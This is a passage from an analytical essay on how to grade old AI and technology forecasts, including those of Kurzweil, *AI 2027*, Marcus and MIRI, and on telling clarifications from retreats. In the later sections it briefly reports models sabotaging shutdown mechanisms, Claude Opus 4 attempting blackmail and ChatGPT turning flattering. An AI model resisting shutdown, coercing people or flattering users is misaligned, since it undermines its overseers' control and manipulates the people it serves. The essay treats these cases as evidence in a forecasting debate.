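Kurzweil's own figures are far higher. Armstrong and colleagues report that he commissioned two reviews of his record, which found 102 of 108 and 127 of 147 predictions correct. They treat both as self-assessments because there is no strong reason to think the reviewers were independent. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists, quotes a breakdown of the second figure in which 115 predictions were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Without those 12, the score falls from 86% to 78%. Luu's own figure for Kurzweil is 7%, according to the summary in *Dan Luu*.

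| Scorer | What they graded | More or less right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's first review | 108 predictions | 94% |
| Kurzweil's second review | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong | 10 predictions for 2009 | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| A stricter reader | Armstrong's 10 predictions | 10–20% |
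| Luu | His own grading | 7% |

At least four things vary from row to row, so the difference between the top and bottom scores shouldn't be attributed solely to reading Kurzweil charitably or harshly.

One difference between the scorings is how they read the predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually, sometimes or at least once Y. Another thought that Kurzweil called things "common" once they were on sale, however few people owned one. The scorings also differ in strictness, as the ten predictions show, and the lists differ in what they include and how finely they divide it. Finally, the scorers have different interests. Kurzweil has a reputation to protect, while Armstrong's volunteers came from LessWrong and a Reddit forum on futurology, where people may already have had opinions about him.

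Differences in factual knowledge make the effect of reading even harder to isolate. The first commenter suggested that assessors might not know how far some technologies had spread, while Kurzweil might think they had spread further than they had. He or she proposed showing assessors Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and counting how many changed their verdicts. This would be a good test, particularly if the assessors also said whether they had learned a new fact or changed their minds about what he meant. Measuring the effect of reading alone would require giving the same statements to assessors randomly assigned charitable, literal or contextual instructions, which neither of Armstrong's trials did.

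The stricter reader's score is the most informative row of the table. Scores for identical text fell by 30 to 40 points, mostly because the reader was stricter.

### Famous predictions in context

Armstrong and colleagues graded Kurzweil as one of five case studies. In the other four, the score depends less on counting and more on how they interpreted the author's claims.

In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", and the problems included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. People now often remember the proposal as a comically overconfident promise to solve AI in two months. Armstrong and colleagues found the full proposal careful and not excessively optimistic, but still concluded that its predictions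 were very wrong, because all the tasks were much harder than the organisers expected.

A literal scorer would ask only whether the group made a significant advance on at least one problem that summer. The organisers might pass this much easier test, since the workshop helped to start several fields of research. The harsher verdict requires a contextual reading, in which the organisers were telling readers that these problems would soon be solved.

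In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, checked whether early AI predictions were as extreme in context as they sound when quoted. He concluded that AI researchers had been very optimistic before the mid-1970s, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions. A scorer who works from a list of famous quotations will tend to repeat this exaggeration, because people pass on the most striking sentence and leave out its qualifications.

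Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". Armstrong and colleagues read this as a claim that AI had a limit digital computers couldn't pass, and marked it wrong. A more charitable scorer could say that Dreyfus meant the limit of the methods used in 1965, which would make him right. That reading is hard to defend, because he also wrote in the same article that people would have to think about non-digital machines in the long run.

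John Searle's score depends even more on the reading. Taken literally, his Chinese room argument contains no forecast, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from it and judged two correct. One was that researchers who built AI by manipulating labelled symbols were wrong to think their programs understood the labels, and wouldn't succeed that way. So Searle has either no record or two successes and one prediction still open. The second score is some evidence about Searle's intuitions, but it shouldn't go on his record as a forecaster, because other people wrote the forecasts more than thirty years later.

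### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Leech (2022), working with the research consultancy Arb, graded the nonfiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. He concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein got about 35% right.

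Arb graded each prediction on correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty ran from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Arb multiplied the two grades to get a "smartness" score. Asimov's predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, and their mean scores were 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness.

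Difficulty is worth measuring because it is easy to be right about the obvious. But multiplying it by the accuracy grade makes the score depend heavily on how ambiguous claims are graded. A clearly correct prediction of something everybody knew earns 2 × 1 = 2 points, while an ambiguous claim that nobody else was making earns 1 × 5 = 5. A stricter scorer who marks the ambiguous claim wrong gives it 0. Lenient grading therefore most helps forecasters who make bold, vague predictions.

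Readers disputed some of Arb's grades. Heinlein made a prediction about space travel in 1950, and one reader thought most people who read it that year would probably have understood it in a sense that turned out false. Heinlein's 1965 comments supported a reading that made him right, but the reader suspected he might have written them for that purpose.

According to Linch (2022), in *Dan Luu*, Luu argued against both Arb and Holden Karnofsky that futurists' record is quite bad overall, and that this is evidence against present-day efforts to predict the far future. He was particularly critical of generous scoring and gave Kurzweil only 7%. The reply *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022) concentrates on his criticism of Karnofsky, who had relied on two earlier analyses to rate Kurzweil's record somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre". It also suggests that Luu may evaluate track records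 very differently.

Part of the disagreement is about what a percentage means. Armstrong thought 42% was impressive, because many of Kurzweil's statements were specific and a random guess would almost never have been right. But nobody can say how impressive it was without knowing how other informed people would have done on the same questions in 1999. One reader, who was in high school when the book came out, remembered marking whether they agreed with each prediction and hoped to find the copy. Even one such copy would provide a fairer comparison than random guessing.

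### A story about 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the near future of AI. He tried to make each year as realistic as he could, but he wasn't confident of every detail. He clearly hoped the story would resemble what happened, and others have scored it on that basis, though a very literal scorer might say that a story contains no forecasts.

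*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) uses Arb's scale to grade the predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rates 19 of the 35 predictions completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 completely wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Kokotajlo scores 54% if only the completely right predictions count, 67% if the ambiguous or partly right ones earn half a point, and 80% if they earn a full point. The grading took about an hour and was mostly intuitive.

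The author also asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to find and grade the predictions. On the same scale of 0 to 2, its correctness grades differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average. The model had no access to the web, so missing information probably explains much of the difference. Scorers can also disagree about which predictions a text contains. The model merged some predictions that the human had listed separately, missed others, and found two that the human had missed.

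*Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post announcing Kokotajlo's next scenario, says "He got it all right" and then lists exceptions. For instance, Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. His date was wrong on a literal reading, but someone who wants to know whether he exaggerated the pace of events will care more that it was too late.

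An anonymous critic in the forum thread *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn* graded some of the same sentences as failures. Kokotajlo had written that by 2023 revenue would be "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so". The 2025 grader thought this was among his most impressive predictions, but the critic laughed at it because AI companies were still losing money on every customer. The critic had read "revenue" as profit. A company's revenue can exceed the cost of training a model while the company still loses money because of its other costs. The critic is a weak and openly hostile source, but this is an unusually clear case of a reading reversing a score.

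Kokotajlo reviewed his own story in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said he had basically missed on AI propaganda, which he had expected to divide Americans into groups with separate internets. He would have claimed success if the split between users of X and Bluesky had gone further. A reader commented that he had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people without open propaganda. That reading is more charitable than Kokotajlo's own, and it leaves out the prediction of separate internets, which was the part anyone could check.

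Collier and Kokotajlo agreed that Kokotajlo had been wrong to expect new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but they disagreed about whether he had made a more general claim. Collier took the error as a sign that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called that an inaccurate reading, because he had predicted neither robots everywhere nor self-driving cars.

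### How the authors of *AI 2027* got 65%

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. Early in 2026, two of the authors graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They reported that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

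The 65% figure describes how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, not the share of predictions that came true. The authors estimated this pace for each measure, with 100% meaning on pace and 50% meaning half as fast. They grouped 15 of these estimates into categories, averaged each category, and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Without the grouping, the 15 estimates have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

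The difference comes from computing power, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power had a pace of 100%, and the other eight, in four categories, had a pace of 50%. The average would be 73% by prediction but 60% by category. The authors preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was less informative than what AI could do. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made them look worse.

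The choice of reading also affects what readers expect next. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, they would start about seven months earlier and end about eleven months earlier. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow down, so they gave an adjusted range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Two of the figures depend heavily on which version of the forecast counts. One is METR's time horizon, here the length of coding task that an AI completes 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path in the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error. A charitable scorer would use the model because it shows what the authors believed, while a contextual scorer should use the graph because readers saw it.

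The other is "uplift", which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. AI Futures Project scored its progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. It had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025 since writing the scenario, but still measured progress from the old starting point. Suppose it had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and now believes that the real rise was from 1.1 to 1.3. Measured from the old starting point, that counts as no progress, even though uplift rose by as much as predicted. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" unfairly harsh. The grade is harsh as a measure of the rate of change, but fair as a measure of whether uplift reached the level the scenario predicted.

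The picture has also changed since the grading. OpenAI's revenue was already slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation was well behind. Later in 2026 the authors said that revenue had moved further ahead and that valuations were about on trend. (They have also revised their forecasts of when AI will automate coding, which some critics treat as a retreat.)

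The authors graded the descriptive passages more loosely and judged most of them to be on pace. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They hadn't seen especially heavy use of either, but thought "the spirit of the prediction" was correct because people were letting agents work more independently. They were less generous about their claim that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since they estimated the actual lead at zero to two months.

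### Outside scorers of *AI 2027*

The LessWrong post *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) divides the *AI 2027* scenario into 53 predictions and gives each one a status. It rates 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its creator, who has no connection with the scenario's authors, counts the first three groups as successes, which gives a success rate of 51%. Grouping the same verdicts differently can give very different rates.

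| What counts as success | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are testable and not "emerging" | 87% |

The creator writes that most predictions about AI's capabilities are running behind, but only four of the 53 have that status. Some of the others running behind are presumably among the 13 marked "emerging", in which case 87% would be far too high.

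The tracker's creator considers 51% broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the two numbers measure different things. If every event in a scenario arrived one month late, the pace would be close to 100%, while a strict scorer would count no successes. The tracker also isn't fully independent, since its creator uses the authors' grading as a reference point. Both use the same example of slow progress, a coding test called SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best AI scores 85% on it by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

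Unlike the authors' average, the tracker suggests that dangers are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Its creator's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. In the scenario, a fictional model called Agent-2 does this in early 2027, about a year later than Mythos did. FutureSearch also judges in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that parts of the forecast have started to come true. Mythos is a fair match for Agent-2's hacking, but a scorer shouldn't assume that it also has Agent-2's other abilities.

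Scorers of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, disagreed about its worst prediction. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) names his claim that freely available models would fall far behind the best ones. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) names his forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest figure at the time of scoring was $60 billion. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, especially as it wasn't yet April. The scorer agreed that the rating was a bit harsh and changed the wording.

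## When is an author's later explanation a clarification, and when is it a retreat?

Writers often take part in scoring their own old forecasts by adding notes to their essays, answering critics in the comments and telling interviewers what they meant. A scorer should consider these explanations, because sometimes only the author can explain a sentence. But the author now knows what happened and usually cares about the score.

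### What authors know

An author knows who the text was for, what it left out and what they were telling colleagues at the time. Skinner therefore gave authors some authority over how their texts are read, but not a veto.

Yudkowsky relied on this kind of knowledge in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He wrote that he had his distinction between beliefs and preferences in mind whenever he discussed these issues, and that a reader whose "clever textual close reading" suggested otherwise had gone wrong and should start over. He wished somebody had archived the old conversations so he could search them for proof. Bensinger added that he had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years and could vouch for them.

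Ten years of conversation is a lot of evidence, and it would be odd for two people to hold a belief all that time without ever stating it. But outsiders can't check those conversations, and Bensinger isn't an independent witness, since he wrote some of the disputed texts. A scorer can instead rely on MIRI's published texts from 2013 and 2015, which already draw the distinction.

Testimony is more convincing when it goes against the author's interest. In the same thread, Bensinger said that in retrospect MIRI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment. He was admitting to unclear writing, but his statement also implies that MIRI had the right view all along, so it goes against his interest less than it seems to.

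### What hindsight does to memory

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to judge the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested how well people remember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

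Later research supports these findings. A team repeated Fischhoff's 1975 experiment in 2021 and found hindsight bias again. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a modest average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. An effect of that size could make people remember "might" as "probably", though it usually won't make them remember "never" as "certainly". Many disputes about old texts are about differences as small as the one between "might" and "probably".

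The experiments measured probabilities, not what people meant by a sentence, so applying them to authors is an extrapolation. It seems safe because Yudkowsky was recalling essays up to sixteen years old and had much more at stake than the students did.

Critics' memories are unreliable too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that they remembered their own forecasts as better than they had been and gave their rivals too little credit. A critic who recalls that "everyone at MIRI used to say" something needs a quotation to support it, as MIRI does when it describes its own past views.

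### Seven defences

Tetlock also asked the experts about forecasts that had failed. They defended themselves in seven ways, and those who had been wrong favoured these defences much more than those who had been right:

- The forecast was conditional, and the condition was never met.
- Something from outside the theory interfered.
- It nearly happened, so the forecast was almost right.
- It hasn't happened yet, so the forecast was only off on timing.
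- Politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much.
- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.
- The forecast gave the outcome a low probability, and unlikely things sometimes happen.

Defences such as "the condition was never met" and "I was almost right" can be true. Soares's broom floods the workshop only if it runs Mickey's program, so "the condition was never met" is a fair answer to someone who cites GPT-4 as a counterexample. A defence looks like a retreat when people use it only when they need it. For example, forecasters who say after a failed prediction that they were almost right should also be willing to say when a successful prediction was almost wrong.

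### Telling the cases apart

An author's later explanation can be a *clarification*, which explains what the text already meant. It can be an *open revision*, in which the author admits to having changed their mind. Or it can be an *unacknowledged retreat*, in which the author swaps in a safer claim and presents it as the original one. Each leaves different evidence:

- **Clarification.** Something the author wrote before the contrary evidence arrived already makes the point.
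- **Open revision.** A dated statement gives the old view and the new one, ideally with the reason for the change.
- **Unacknowledged retreat.** The new reading appears only after the contrary evidence, and earlier texts point the other way.

People often don't write down what seems obvious to them, so the lack of an earlier text supporting a later explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is a retreat. If nothing from the time suggests either a clarification or a retreat, the scorer should say so.

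Paul Christiano's reply to a complaint by Barnett is a good example of an open revision. He summarised what he had believed about alignment from 2014 to 2020, linked to the texts and said plainly that he had been wrong to expect *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error, to use most of the computing power. Developers then began to rely on it more heavily to train models that reason at length, and a reader asked whether he had been less wrong than he thought, so even an honest admission may need revising.

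One kind of retreat is best known as the *motte and bailey*, a name the philosopher Nicholas Shackel gave it in 2005. In a motte and bailey castle, the bailey is a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend, and the motte is a mound with a cramped tower that is easy to defend. Shackel used the term for people who put forward a bold claim, fall back on a modest one when critics attack, and return to the bold one when the critics leave. The return is essential, because someone who moves to the modest claim and stays there has conceded. The same person must also make both claims, since a movement can contain some people who honestly believe the bold claim and others who believe only the modest one.

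The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory from contrary evidence. He judged the repair by whether it predicted anything new. By the 1820s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory said it should. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another planet, Vulcan, but nobody confirmed a sighting, and Einstein explained the orbit without it. Lakatos called a series of repairs *progressive* if it kept predicting new facts and some of those predictions were confirmed, and *degenerating* if it only explained failures afterwards. He let people stick with a degenerating theory as long as they kept a public record of its successes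 and failures.

Suppose an author later says that good behaviour in today's models was always to be expected and that trouble will start above some level of ability. This could be a clarification if the author says roughly where that level is, or what we should see before models reach it. It is a retreat if the author raises the level each time a model passes it.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

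The most direct accusation of retreat comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They published it on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, yet insist that each new result fits what they had always said. They add that it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting their old claims or the claims were always too vague to be proved wrong.

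A scorer needs to distinguish a claim that was later reinterpreted, which is a retreat, from a forecast that was only too vague to grade. The review doesn't set any old claim beside its new interpretation, so it can't show which happened. Barnett's 2023 essay quotes the old texts, so it is much better evidence.

The review also seems to contradict itself. It calls the theory unfalsifiable, but also says that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch them doing so. A theory that predicts something we don't see is falsifiable. The charge makes more sense as an accusation of motte and bailey, where the theory's natural reading failed and its defenders retreated to one that can't fail.

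Barnett and colleagues find their best material in the book's online appendix. There, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update, and say they look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. But they also say that we can learn very little from friendly behaviour, because developers trained the models until they acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office.

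Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right to treat the two kinds of behaviour differently, because behaviour that survives training against it is more informative than behaviour that training rewards. But if bad behaviour supports a theory, its absence has to count against the theory at least a little. Suppose the chance of seeing such behaviour in a set of tests is 30% if the theory of alien drives is true and 10% if the rival theory is true. Seeing it favours alien drives by 3 to 1. Not seeing it multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78, so someone who started at 50% should drop to about 44%. Anyone who counts the six cases as evidence has to accept this small drop too.

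Defenders of the book's kind of argument replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behaviour in question may not appear, or may be easy to correct, until systems are very capable. The same commenter complained that people dismiss bad behaviour in experiments as artificial. That complaint is fair, because an optimist who dismisses every experiment as artificial and every real incident as rare has an unfalsifiable theory too. But the defence of logical argument is weaker than it looks, because a valid argument can still have false premises, and an author can't yet build a track record from arguments about future systems.

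Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* called this a cop-out, since it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Another replied that we can predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. The example shows that such forecasts are possible, but we trust climate models because researchers have tested them against decades of past temperatures. Yudkowsky needs similar evidence, and his shorter-range forecasts have a mixed record.

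### Tests that Barnett set in advance

Barnett's underlying complaint is that readers can save any theory from refutation if they choose a charitable interpretation after the event. His example is a 2019 blog post by the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who warned that a household robot told to clean might do damage because its programmers forgot to say what it should leave alone.

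He predicted that if someone built a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleaned a room well, broke no vases and let its owner switch it off, many people would say this had never been the hard part. Because he wrote down the excuse before the event, readers can check whether anyone had offered it earlier.

One reader found an old comment in which someone warned that research on stopping robots from breaking vases might fail badly on very intelligent systems, and could even make things worse. Barnett replied that this showed only that some people doubted the solutions would scale up, not that anyone expected the robot to be easy. He was right about that comment. Its writer can say without retreating that such research doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence, but can't use the comment to claim to have always known that researchers would manage the robot.

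Shah's own answer was more open. He said he had started out thinking of the problem as writing a utility function for an AI, and that this was "clearly wrong" in hindsight. He also warned against reading too much into papers and posts for machine-learning researchers, because reviewers might reject a paper if its authors gave their real motive. That is useful context, but it also means the published reasons weren't always the authors' real ones.

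A second test concerns models that accept being shut down. An old page on Arbital, MIRI's reference site, said that once an AI understands that it is a program on a computer and that shutdown would stop it from acting, we should expect it to look for ways to prevent shutdown. Current models can explain both facts. Barnett thought the page was becoming hard to defend, and predicted that models would stay about as willing to accept correction over the next few years, even as they got better at acting on their own.

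One defender answered that the page was about a "consequentialist" agent, one that chooses actions for their results, and language models were barely consequentialist. The word is in the original, so this is a clarification. The defender then openly revised his view, admitting that he and Yudkowsky had expected a machine to pursue goals before it understood its own situation, and that language models had surprised him by doing the reverse. Barnett replied that if helpful assistants never become the kind of agent the page describes, the page may be true but doesn't matter.

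Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and linked this to Omohundro's 2008 paper. Neel Nanda, who studies how models work internally, described a follow-up in which the models seemed mainly to be trying to finish their maths problems. When the researchers told them that allowing shutdown mattered more, the resistance stopped. According to a reply defending Palisade's work, this couldn't be the full explanation, because some models had resisted even after explicit instructions. A scorer shouldn't count Palisade's report as a success for Omohundro until it is clearer why the models resisted shutdown.

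The strawberry task is a worse test. Barnett wrote in 2023 that he didn't expect near-future AIs to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron "or any other functionally similar tasks", which presumably include putting a strawberry on a plate. A kitchen robot could do that without refuting Yudkowsky, who was asking about an arbitrarily powerful agent. In a harder version, the AI has to make a copy of a strawberry and do nothing else. One participant in these debates suspected that even a well-aligned AI would refuse, because people would be dying every second that it did nothing to help. If so, failing the task would be very weak evidence that an AI is misaligned.

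### A most likely year and a headline

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their date for the end of the world. On 27 January AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists three mistakes in the coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared its old *most likely* year with its new *median*, the date by which it gave the forecast event a 50% chance of happening. Others attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from his co-author Eli Lifland's settings on the team's website.

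The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

The complaint passes the test for a clarification. Kokotajlo had written publicly in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, that his median for AGI was now 2028, so he didn't invent the later date to escape a failure. But the same post also records a large, open revision. The table treats a bare year as the middle of that year, as the team does.

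| | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |

The newspapers made a bad comparison, but they were right that the forecasts had moved back, and roughly right about how far. Lifland's moved further than the three years between the 2027 of the title and Kokotajlo's new date. In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he put his shift at "one to three years or something like that". He was speaking loosely about several milestones, but the discrepancy is a small example of why a dated record is better than even a recent memory.

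The team accepts part of the blame for the confusion, conceding that it didn't report its old medians very prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved by publication, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Lifland thinks the title contributed to people's focus on the year. A contextual scorer should therefore treat 2027 as the team's most likely year, since an informed reader could have discovered that, but should not accuse casual readers of bad faith for believing the title.

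A critic could still say that the team is using Tetlock's "off on timing" defence. In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 it was almost five. If it stays about five years away for another decade, the critic will have a good case. So far the record doesn't look like a series of excuses, because his median has also moved earlier, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020. The team has also kept grading itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from the team's earlier figure of 65%.

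### A sceptic's moving examples

People make the same accusation against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models. In early 2020 he published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up. GPT-3 did better on such questions, and Marcus then published a new list of failures with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that a newer version of GPT-3 could answer many of those questions too, and predicted that the pattern would continue.

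If each list was a forecast of what language models would never do, Marcus retreated from one list to the next. But he and Davis had written in 2020, before Alexander's criticism, that the real problem was unreliability, because nobody could tell in advance which wording of a question would get a sensible answer. The explanation therefore counts as a clarification. It also partly passes Lakatos's test, since it implied that larger models would keep making strange mistakes, and they did. On this reading, though, Marcus can't use the individual questions as evidence of a permanent limit.

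Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" is harder to defend. It did say that the measures that improved with scale weren't measures of real understanding, and he can fairly point to that. But it also suggested that the method might already be approaching diminishing returns, and most readers would have taken the title to mean that progress was about to slow. GPT-4 came out a year later. If Marcus now says he was writing only about reliability, he is keeping the article's narrower claim and dropping the broader one.

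Marcus has also made testable predictions, which he is accused of avoiding. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would pass fewer than three of five tests by 2029. The tests included following a film well enough to answer questions about it, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet, but the tests can still be used to score Marcus's prediction.

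## Can the three readings be combined in one scoring procedure?

One way to reconcile the three readings is to choose among them according to why someone is returning to an old prediction. Someone who wants to know whether an argument about AI risk is sound today should read it charitably, and may even repair it, because clumsy wording in an old essay is not evidence about machines. Someone settling a bet should read the prediction literally, because the bettors agreed to those words. Someone judging an author's record should read in context, because people at the time could rely only on what they had reason to think the author was saying.

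Lawyers argue about something similar. Sunstein (2015) argues in *There Is Nothing That Interpretation Just Is* that the idea of interpretation doesn't commit judges to any one method, so anyone who favours one must defend it on normative grounds. Ekins replies in *Objects of Interpretation* that the central point of constitutional interpretation is to understand what the people who made the law intended to convey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*, most writers on the subject compare methods without asking what interpretation is for.

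Scorers don't need to settle that dispute, because even if every text has one true meaning, they still have to decide what to grade. For example, a badly drafted condition in a bet can bind both bettors as written, even if both know what one of them meant by it.

### "The argument was right all along"

Matching readings to purposes is difficult because scorers shift from one purpose to another. The sentence "the argument was right all along" makes this very easy, because it can mean that some version of the argument is sound today, that the author published that version at the time, or that people who believed the author ended up with accurate expectations. A charitable reading can help show the first of these, but not the other two.

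If a defender of Soares's broom example points out that it illustrated a real gap in the mathematics, and then adds that the argument was right all along, listeners will think that Soares's warning about capable machines has come true.

Critics make the reverse error when they argue that because the talk was a poor guide to GPT-4, its reasoning about Mickey's program was wrong.

A good test is to ask the speaker which version of the argument they mean, where the author published it, and what a reader should have expected as a result. People can check a claim such as "In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could make a powerful AI safe by writing out a short wish, and nobody has." If the speaker can't be that specific, the credit probably belongs to whoever improved the argument later.

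The purpose view therefore works only if scorers write down their purpose first and don't use the verdict for anything else. The procedure below is for judging an author's record.

### The steps

1. Fix the edition and its date. The 2013 reprint of Vinge's essay lacks the abstract, and Yudkowsky's essay on wishes now opens with a note from 2024, so two scorers can grade different texts under the same title.
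2. Identify the kind of statement. If it is a story or a toy problem that makes no claim about the real world, record "no forecast" and stop.
3. List the admissible readings before looking at outcomes, or have someone else list them. A reading is admissible if an informed reader of the time could have held it. This excludes a chess victory as a test of Vinge's forecast.
4. Weight the readings by evidence from the time, starting with the rest of the text. The weights should add up to 1.
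5. Score each reading from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right) without regard to its weight. Leave a reading open if its deadline hasn't passed. (Where two authors made rival claims, the scorer can ask instead whose believers would have been more surprised.)
6. Report the lowest and highest scores along with the weighted average.
7. Apply the same rule to the author's opponents, choosing their passages in the same way.

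This procedure gives contextual reading priority over the other two. The scorer treats the literal and charitable readings as candidates and uses contextual evidence to decide how much weight each gets, while allowing for uncertainty about what the context shows.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an author wrote in 2005 that "computers will be translating most documents by 2020." The author, weights and scores in this example are invented. One scorer finds three admissible readings and gives them the weights in the "First scorer" column. A second scorer accepts the same readings and scores but gives more weight to the rough-draft reading.

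| Reading | First scorer's weight | Second scorer's weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers will translate most documents without human help | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Computers will produce a draft that people correct | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Computers will translate most routine documents, such as manuals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first scorer's result is (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.35. The second scorer's is (0.4 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.55. Both should report a range from 0 to 1.

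Scorers who used only one reading would disagree far more. Those who picked the most favourable reading would give the author 1. If they picked the most likely reading instead, they would give 0 under the first scorer's weights and 1 under the second's, even though the two scorers differ only modestly in their opinion about 2005. With the weighted average, the same difference of opinion changes the score by 0.2.

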